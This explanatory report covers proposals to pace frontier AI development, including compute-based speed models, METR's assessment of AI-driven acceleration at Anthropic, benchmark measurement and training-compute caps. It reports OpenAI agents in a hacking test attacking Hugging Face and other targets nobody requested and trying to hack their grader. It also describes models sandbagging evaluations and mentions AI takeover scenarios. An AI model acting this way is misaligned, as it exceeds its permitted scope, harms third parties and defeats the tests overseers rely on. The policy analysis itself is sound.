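# Adjusting the speed of AI development instead of stopping it

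## What pacing means and what sets the speed of AI progress

Pacing means limiting how fast frontier artificial intelligence (AI) models improve, with a limit that companies or governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Customers can generally keep using existing models. Proposals to slow AI are several years old, but pacing became a serious policy idea only in July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to do it. By mid-September, the heads of several of those companies had endorsed pacing.

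In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) described pacing as choosing how fast AI development proceeds, and added that no one knows what this means in practice. Definitions differ on what would be slowed. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defined pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level appears in a given jurisdiction. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) defined it as running frontier research and development (R&D) below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. Slowing research may not delay a given capability, because a company working well below full speed might still reach a dangerous capability early if one idea worked better than anyone expected.

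### Pauses, bans and safety standards

A pause stops progress for a stated time. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for six months without any model more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4. A ban stops it with no date for resuming. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was pressing for a law that would force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. A fixed safety standard does not limit the rate of progress. It sets requirements for a model, such as refusing to help with a biological weapon, and a developer that meets them in a week may start on the next model the week after.

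These categories overlap. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing means giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders time to confirm that they have, and does not mean halting training or technical progress. (To align a model is to make it reliably pursue what its developers intend.) That is close to a safety standard. The AI Futures Project counts a temporary pause among its options for pacing, along with a ceiling on the risk a company may impose. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), an early case for taking the subject seriously, included under "slowing down" halting whole categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. Pacing is distinct in that someone can set the speed anywhere between zero and full, and change it when the evidence changes.

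### The inputs to progress

Training is the process in which a model adjusts to data. Developers get better models by using more computing power, or *compute*, in training and by finding algorithms that get more out of the same compute. Engineers measure compute in arithmetic operations for a single training run and in chip-hours for a whole company.

Better algorithms come from research. People, and increasingly AI systems, think of ideas and write code to test them, and the tests run on chips. A company therefore needs compute for experiments as well as for the final training run, and the experiments seem to use far more of it. Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* puts final training runs at only about 10% of R&D compute, although that figure comes mainly from one estimate for a single company in a single year. If it is roughly right, a limit on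 the size of training runs would leave most research compute unrestricted. The limit would still have some effect on research, because some methods only show their benefits at large scale. Calero's example is reasoning, which would not have worked meaningfully in a model as small as GPT-2, however many experiments anyone ran.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year, so a developer can reach a given result with about 3.5 times less compute than a year before. The paper also forecasts "time horizon", the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon. Larsen and Dean (2026) conclude in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that any scheme that slows AI must either reduce one of the inputs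 (training compute, experiment compute, human or automated labour) or impose a safeguard that makes developers use those inputs less efficiently.

How much a given cut would slow things depends on how the inputs combine. Much of the recent debate relies on a formula that Ryan Greenblatt proposed in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

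The exponents mean that a 1% increase in labour alone speeds up research by about 0.55%, and a 1% increase in compute alone speeds it up by about 0.45%. Because the exponents add up to one, doubling both inputs doubles the speed, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by about 1.46. The exponents are assumptions. Greenblatt considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order, and trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold.

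In Greenblatt's example, AI assistance is worth as much to a company as having all its staff work four times faster. With compute unchanged and an exponent of 0.55 on labour, algorithmic progress speeds up by 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times. Greenblatt attributes roughly two thirds of all AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which the faster staff do not affect, so overall progress runs about 1.75 times faster. To double the overall speed, staff would have to work about 5.3 times faster. These results depend a good deal on the exponent, since 0.7 would multiply algorithmic progress by 2.6 and 0.3 by only 1.5.

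The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much cutting compute would slow progress. If a company's R&D compute falls by half and its labour stays the same, algorithmic progress drops to about 73% of its former speed. If compute falls to one tenth, progress drops to about 35%. The actual drop would be larger wherever AI systems do much of the labour, because they run on the same chips and cutting compute would reduce their labour too.

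A product of this kind also assumes that extra labour can always make up for some missing compute. If the two inputs work only in nearly fixed proportions, a company that adds a million AI researchers will soon have them all waiting for experiments to finish. Whether AI could speed up its own development without more hardware depends partly on how easily labour can replace compute, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate from the records of four leading developers between 2014 and 2024.

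### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. In the formula, AI becomes part of the labour, so progress increases labour, which speeds up further progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei's follow-up essay, describes it as a spectrum. At the mild end, companies have used models for years to write code that filters data or to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the far end, a model would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding, and the successor would do the same. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon.

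Evidence from inside one company suggests that we have already passed the mild end. The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The 80% figure is also disputable. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) applied Greenblatt's formula and pointed out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute. Counting that extra compute separately brings AI's share below half.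 It also strengthens the case for limits on R&D compute, because compute then explains more of the acceleration.

Speed is itself a worry because much of what protects people from a dangerous system takes calendar time. Safety researchers have to find out how a model misbehaves, and legislators have to pass laws. If capabilities that once took two years to arrive come in six months, this work has a quarter of the time. If the acceleration compounds, the interval keeps shrinking. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) extrapolated from the acceleration at Anthropic to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts, within a year. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, and it depends on the acceleration compounding, which a shortage of compute or good ideas could prevent.

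### How pacing became a proposal in 2026

On 28 July 2026, news broke of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from employees of frontier AI companies. It had 1,134 signatures at first and 1,171 later, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Stan (2026) stressed in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they wanted the option to slow down and were not yet asking anyone to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI officially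 endorsed the letter.

That same month, during a test of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents attacked targets no one had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. In the essay of 12 September, Amodei gave the break-in as one of two reasons for slowing down. Amodei conceded that the damage was minimal, but feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The other reason was recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI.

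Amodei also explained why slowing down had made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world and could hardly deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what goes wrong. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. The essay's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to a company, and moves on to coordination among companies in democracies and then between governments worldwide. In November Amodei added a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one.

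Leaders of other AI companies responded within hours. Berkowitz records that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Musk heads the developer SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early that afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and the details needed working through. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, objected that a slowdown would let China catch up, and dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their call for a slowdown was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the regulated companies.

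### Why brake by degrees

Calero makes the fullest argument for an adjustable limit over a stop. It rests on the idea of a critical window, the range of capability in which preparation achieves the most. In this range, AI is close enough to the dangerous level for experiments to be informative and for AI to help with safety work, but has not yet reached it. Extra time inside the window is worth much more than extra time before it.

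Suppose AI at full speed would reach the window in a year and take another year to pass through it. A six-month pause today would delay entry from month 12 to month 18, but the passage would still take a year. It may take less, because chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause and developers can make a sudden jump when it ends. Calero calls this stored-up potential an overhang. Halving the speed throughout the window would make the passage take two years.

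Nobody knows where the window is, though, and people may not recognise it even when they are in it. Stopping too early holds AI at a level where researchers learn little from safety work, and keeps them from getting the information that would show where the danger begins. Preparation at any one level eventually brings diminishing returns, and some slow progress would then be more useful than more waiting. A limit that can be relaxed allows for this. Relaxing it also reduces some of the overhang, which otherwise makes the limit harder to enforce every year, as more actors become able to break it and stand to gain more by doing so.

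Slowing down also has drawbacks. Staying longer in the window gives spies more time to steal a model, and the extra time helps only if people use it to prepare. Calero also says a pause would still be right if harm arrives abruptly at some level of capability, if there are no warning signs before it, if safety work becomes little more productive as the danger approaches, or if preparation needs more time than any slowdown could provide.

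### The case for a halt

Those who want a halt believe that several of these conditions hold now. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls for a pause on AI R&D as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, followed by hard negotiation for an international slowdown. Lifland does not believe that researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. On this view, the slowdown must last many years, and partial measures would add only months. Larsen and Dean estimate that even a strict measure, holding capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration by about a year, which they judge most likely insufficient to prevent AI from taking over.

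Amodei rejects a stop as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. He and Lifland disagree mostly about the last point. Slowing down can provide enough time if making AI safe takes only one or two extra years, but halving the speed would fall far short if it takes ten.

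Amodei describes current models as an almost endless gold mine of insight. This somewhat supports the case for a halt, since it implies that researchers could work with models at today's level for a long time before their returns diminished. The overhang is also a weaker objection to a long halt than to a short one because, as Calero concedes, several years of restriction would reduce demand for chips and so slow hardware improvement too. A halt is also comparatively simple to enforce. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use all their compute to run finished models for customers, which would leave none for training, though staff could still find ways to run those models more cheaply.

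If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States end the halt and resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

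## Measuring how fast AI is advancing

Nobody can sensibly tighten or loosen a limit on AI development without knowing how fast AI is advancing. Capability has no natural unit, so researchers infer its growth from test scores, the length of the tasks that models can finish, and what happens inside AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Outsiders depend almost entirely on the information that companies choose to release.

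### Scores that combine many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and it stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, which can happen quickly. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research, models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

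The research group Epoch AI gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Fitting all these values to the known scores at once puts models on a common scale, even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. As new models approach the maximum score on easy benchmarks, harder ones are used to distinguish them.

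Epoch's trend for the best models is about 16.6 points a year, or 1.4 points a month. Anyone can follow the index for public models, and it is updated whenever a developer releases a model and someone runs the tests. Measuring speed takes longer, because speed is the slope of a line through several models' scores. If a limit halved the pace, the best score after three months would be only about two points lower than without the limit. On Anthropic's own version of the index, dprkay (2026) found gaps nearly as large, 1.6 to 1.7 points, between what appear to be versions of the same model (*dprkay's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong). A regulator watching the index could easily need half a year or more to see whether a limit was working.

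The slope also depends on which models are included. When Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated, it prepared four versions of the data. One included only models that beat every earlier release, and another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### The length of task a model can finish

METR's time horizon uses a more intuitive unit, task length. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR previously estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year. It then revised the test for 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. On the revised figures, *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, doubling about every three and a half months,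 and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

The method needs tasks that the model fails, and METR is running out of them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the set, and METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 hours to 66, as Understanding AI reported. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the figure was at least 16 hours. New tasks are expensive because timing one person on a 66-hour task takes more than a week and a half of full-time work. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter most for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

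### Gaming the tests

Developers can train models for specific benchmarks and currently have commercial reasons to score high, so a rising index may partly reflect models that fit the benchmarks better. Benchmark designers also respond to new models by writing harder tests. dprkay suspects that this interaction may make scores follow straight lines regardless of the underlying progress.

A speed limit tied to test scores would reverse the usual incentive to score high, because a low score would leave a developer more room to continue. The developer could test a model with poor tools or too little computing time, keep its best model out of the test, or train the model to fail certain tasks. A capable model might also recognise a test and underperform without being told to. Secret questions help against training for the test, and outside testers who choose the set-up and have access to unreleased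 models help against deliberate underperformance. Neither measure helps much if a model is strong at something the tests don't cover.

Revenue is harder to fake. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8 times in 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, since it had been growing at about 10 times a year while OpenAI had been growing at 3 to 4. Revenue would also be a poor gauge for pacing, because it arrives only after release and would probably keep growing if research slowed, as customers found new uses for existing models.

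### Indicators inside companies

A company can use a model in its own research for months before releasing it, so public tests give late warning of recursive self-improvement. Several internal indicators could give earlier warning.

A company can easily ask its staff every month how much AI speeds them up, but the answers are unreliable. In METR's early-2025 experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models posed little risk of automating research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Later self-reports were much higher, with a median of 4 times as much output in March 2026 and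 informal reports of about 12 times by the autumn.

Companies can also measure how much code their contributors merge. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if coding took half of researchers' time before AI, and AI did nothing for the other half, output per researcher rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. But AI may write longer code for the same job. With a rough correction of 1.83 for length, the eightfold increase becomes 4.4-fold, and the gain per researcher falls to a factor of around 2. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

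A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems, but METR (2026) found that comparing developers' work with and without AI is no longer reliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Their refusals probably biased the estimated speedup downwards, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have skewed the sample further. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids these refusals by giving everyone AI and randomly assigning the model. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training) an existing model. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task with a clear score, and it compared two models, so it does not measure the speedup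 over working without AI. However, testers could repeat it for each new model and combine the results to track the speedup over time.

On 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic published three measurements, with methods that other companies could copy. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the first as how much AI R&D is done by AI itself. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that the concern is a shift from AI that collaborates with people to AI that leads, for instance by choosing the direction of research. Judging who led a piece of work is partly subjective, and AI's share can rise without research getting faster, but the trend may still give early warning. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude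 would be leading research there by mid-2027.

The second measurement is how well people can oversee the actions of AI agents on Anthropic's systems and intervene in them. This affects how fast AI can safely advance, though it does not measure speed itself. If agents do twice as much work and people can check only as much as before, oversight has worsened even if capabilities have not changed.

The third is how Anthropic divides its compute. Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI R&D, and therefore a possible way to control the pace of development. The weak point is that the labels are ambiguous, because an experiment that makes a model more reliable can count as either safety or capabilities work.

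Anthropic published an internal snapshot of all three measures and said it would expect the numbers to shift if companies coordinated on pacing. A company can take these measurements as often as it likes, but outsiders see them only when it publishes them. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor the measurements.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study of how fast one AI company is advancing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models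 but no payment. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers reduces the figure to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure of 1.3 or 3.

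Unreleased models make it hard to maintain that the rate of AI progress has not changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest class of model, and no change in the rate. The unreleased models do not settle the size of the change. When dprkay redrew the graph to allow for a jump at Mythos, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one.

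The change in slope may have another explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards) points out that the slope of the ECI trend for the whole frontier had already roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from the new training method later. This fits METR's view that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025. METR's guess of 80% for AI is about the acceleration as of October 2026.

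Outsiders cannot check that guess. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR reported that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose that the redactions covered intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but the public has to take much of the conclusion on trust. METR also wrote that much of the full evidence had several plausible interpretations. In the report, one Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation is redacted and described only as a non-AI factor.

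METR disclosed some pressures on its own judgement too. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could later lose access to companies if it criticised redactions.

A small difference in this measurement can have large consequences, because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress, if AI plausibly caused the increase. In August the company published a document saying that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version said AI had plausibly already more than doubled it, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a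 low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This measurement, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3, cannot distinguish 1.9 from 2.

### How much of the acceleration comes from compute

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Tadepalli points out that METR's conclusion does not cover the rest of R&D compute. Some of this goes into experiments, and Denain and Wu of Epoch AI note that some also goes into artificial training data and models that companies never release.

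Tadepalli's argument starts from Greenblatt's formula, which has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for R&D compute. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They then have K times as many ideas to test, so each extra chip-hour is worth more. If the price of a chip-hour stays the same however many the company uses, it is worth the company's while to increase its compute K times as well. Progress then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals K. By the exponents, 55% of the gain comes from AI's help to researchers and 45% from the extra compute.

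Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, gives the result as 44% of the acceleration attributed to AI, 36% to compute and 20% unexplained.

The assumption about cost is weak, as Tadepalli admits. Anthropic has to buy the extra chips or take them from training and customers, and each further chip-hour is likely to cost more than the last. If the cost rises steeply, the company adds less compute, and AI accounts for more of the joint gain. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute. In that case, making researchers four times as productive would lead the company to increase its compute by only about 50%. A steep rise matters less if ideas and experiments are hard to substitute for each other, because the company then needs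 the compute at almost any price. Some of the interviews suggest that substitution is hard, including one with a researcher who was held up by ideas and compute but no longer by code.

AI would also get more credit if labour mattered far more than the formula assumes, for example with an exponent of 0.9. Tadepalli doubts that it does, because AI companies seem to spend less on staff than on R&D compute, and a sensible company spends on each input roughly in proportion to what it contributes. This evidence is weaker for Anthropic because Epoch AI could not separate the company's staff costs from its other spending. Tadepalli also infers the growth in R&D compute from what a rational company would do, rather than measuring it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway.

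Tadepalli's account does make the other estimates easier to reconcile. Cotra reasons that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. With a fixed supply of compute for experiments, researchers would have to work at least 4 to 9 times as fast, and perhaps 10, because researchers find the easy ideas first. That is far above Kwa's estimate of 2.5. If R&D compute grew along with productivity, a gain of about 2.5 would be nearly enough. This explanation is only suggestive because the two estimates cover different months, but it relies less on what staff say about their own speed.

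METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then neither gain would have happened without AI, and 80% could be a fair figure for AI's role. But someone choosing a limit needs to know what would happen if only one input stopped growing. Suppose AI triples researchers' productivity. If compute triples too, algorithms improve three times as fast. If a rule prevents that extra growth in compute, they improve about 1.8 times as fast (3^0.55), and more than half of the acceleration disappears. If Anthropic added little compute, a cap on R&D compute would have removed much less, and restrictions on using new models for research would do more.

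The split also affects what should trigger a limit. Kwa considers a company whose compute grows eightfold in two years while AI makes its researchers 3.5 times as productive. Under the formula, its research would run about five times as fast. AI assistance accounts for only a factor of 2, so the company would only just have reached a threshold set at AI doubling the speed of research.

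## Limits on the growth of training compute

If compute accounts for much of the recent acceleration, limiting compute is an obvious way to slow AI development. The oldest proposals cap the number of arithmetic operations in any single training run. Developers know roughly how many operations a run will take before they start, because the total is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them perform 10^25 operations in about a month.

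*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives several reasons for regulating AI through training compute. Officials can estimate it in advance and verify it afterwards, and the largest runs cost so much that a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies. But training compute has no agreed definition. Most estimates count only the final pre-training run, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. The European Union's AI Act also counts later training and the production of artificial data. If a cap used the narrower definition, a developer could stop pre-training at the limit and then use as much compute as it liked for further training.

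A fixed cap on training compute stops the largest runs from growing. If the cap rises on a schedule, it limits how fast they grow, and regulators can tighten or loosen that limit by changing the yearly increase.

### The 0.2 OOMs target

Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, proposed that humanity limit the growth of training runs to 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the cap would rise by 10^0.2, or about 1.58 times, each year. It would double every 18 months and grow tenfold every five years:

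log₁₀(cap) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

The proposed cap on a training run is 10^24 operations for 2022 and 6.3 × 10^24 for 2026. Nardo judged the 2022 figure to be roughly the size of the largest runs at the time. Nardo took the idea from the Paris climate agreement's 2°C target, which people can support for different reasons and pursue through different policies. The proposal therefore includes no means of enforcement. Nardo also argued that faster growth would bring little benefit, because an economy needs five to ten years to adapt to a shock on the scale of ChatGPT.

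Nardo set the starting date in the past so that nobody could get a looser cap by dragging out the negotiations. This put the cap below models that already existed. Nardo estimated that training GPT-4 took 2.8 × 10^25 operations, which the schedule would not have allowed until March 2029. One commenter thought this made adoption much less likely, since every company without its own GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status for years. The problem is worse now. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took 5 × 10^26 operations, which the schedule would not allow until 2035. A government adopting the idea today would probably have to keep the growth rate but start the cap at the size of current training runs.

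The compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year between 2010 and May 2024. The table compares growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (about 1.6 times) with a trend of 4.5 times a year, both starting from 1.

| Years | Cap (1.58 times a year) | Trend (4.5 times a year) | Trend divided by cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 20 | 8 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 91 | 23 |
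| 5 | 10 | about 1,850 | about 185 |

The last column depends heavily on the assumed trend. If training runs would otherwise grow fourfold a year, the gap after five years is about 100-fold, and at fivefold a year it is about 310-fold. Nardo assumed growth of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.2 times a year, which gives a gap of only about 32-fold. The trend may also slow without a cap, because money and chips are limited and very large clusters are hard to run.

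### The compute overhang

The main objection to such a cap is that it creates a *compute overhang*, because developers acquire computing power faster than they are allowed to use it for larger runs. A commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* argued that the cap should therefore rise slightly faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Another replied that the cap would already do so, since it doubles every 18 months, and the first commenter agreed.

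Moore's law understates how fast an overhang can grow, because it describes a single chip and an overhang depends on all the chips a developer can get. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses a forecast in which the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 2.25 times a year, because the number of chips grows 1.35 times and their efficiency 1.65 times. After five years the stock would be 58 times as large and the cap only ten times as high, so each permitted run would use about a sixth of the share of the world's chips that it used at the start. This sixfold gap is much smaller than the 185-fold gap under the past trend, which also relied on developers devoting an ever larger share of the world's chips to their biggest runs.

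Developers already have far more hardware than a run under Nardo's cap would need. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. If OpenAI could use them all for one run, it would reach Nardo's limit for 2026 in under three hours. OpenAI uses most of these chips for other work, such as serving customers, but a company could reassign many of its chips much faster than it could build a new data centre.

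### How large a jump would follow

Suppose that a cap of 0.2 OOMs a year ends suddenly after five years. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models of what happens next. In the first, developers immediately catch up with where they would have been without the cap. Their next training runs are 185 times as large as the last capped ones, a jump equal to about three and a half years of growth at the old trend. In the second, growth resumes at its old rate from the capped level, so there is no jump and the delay is permanent. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall between the two but does not say where.

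Full catch-up is unlikely because developers learn from each run how to do the next. A company that has never trained anything near the new size will waste compute on failures it would otherwise have solved earlier. Less capable models also bring in less revenue and investment and help less with research, so after five slow years the industry would own fewer chips than the trend implies. But the cap lets research continue, and researchers could accumulate methods that only show their full value in large runs. Developers would then recover some of the lost progress in algorithms when they recover the lost compute.

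The size of the jump also depends on how the cap ends. A court ruling or a panic about a foreign rival could end it overnight. AI Impacts recommends planning for the end from the start, for instance with a ceiling that rises gradually. But closing a 185-fold gap in three years, while the trend continued at 4.5 times a year, would require raising the ceiling about 26-fold each year. Regulators would do better to allow faster growth early, or to leave part of the gap open indefinitely. An overhang does no harm by itself if the cap holds, and one of Nardo's commenters thought that stopping people from exploiting it might be easier than solving alignment on a very short timescale.

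A cap on training leaves another kind of overhang. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. By one estimate, GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train and about eight to run. If the number of chips grew for years while models stayed the same size, and a dangerous model then escaped, there would be enough chips to run many more copies of it.

### How capability rises under a cap

The main weakness of a training cap is that models can improve without larger runs, partly because algorithms get better. An older estimate equated the effect of better algorithms to doubling training compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 a year. The 2025 forecast of time horizons uses a factor of 3.5 a year. Multiplying the growth of compute by this factor gives the growth of *effective compute*, the amount a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old algorithms.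 Effective compute grows by a factor of about 16 a year without a cap (4.5 × 3.5) and about 5.5 a year with Nardo's cap (1.58 × 3.5).

If capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, the cap slows progress to about 62% of its former speed. Compute alone would grow at 31% of its former rate, down from 0.65 OOMs a year to 0.2. The model behind the 2025 forecast gives a figure close to 31% for overall progress, because it assumes that algorithms improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly. That assumption fits a limit on all of a company's compute, but a cap on the size of a run doesn't restrict most experiments. The 62% figure is therefore probably more accurate, and AI researchers working faster could raise it.

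Nardo foresaw this problem. The proposal measures a model's "effective training footprint", which includes any earlier model it builds on and all later training. If a new method cuts the compute needed to reach a given score by some factor, the footprint of every model that uses it rises by the same factor. If methods improve by 3.5 times a year, developers would have to cut the raw compute in their largest runs by more than half every year to stay within the schedule. Someone would also have to measure the gain from each method, including those that companies keep secret. One commenter suggested adjusting the cap according to a basket of benchmarks, as economists measure inflation with a basket of goods. This is more practical, but it gives developers a reason to do badly on the benchmarks.

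Models can also improve by reasoning for longer when they answer. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this undermines laws that identify dangerous models by the compute used in pre-training. Such laws are based on the assumption that capability comes from ever larger training runs by a few rich companies, whose chips officials can track. Nobody has directly measured how longer reasoning affects a cap on training compute. The best indication is the steeper ECI trend since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but that trend reflects both training models to reason and letting them reason for longer.

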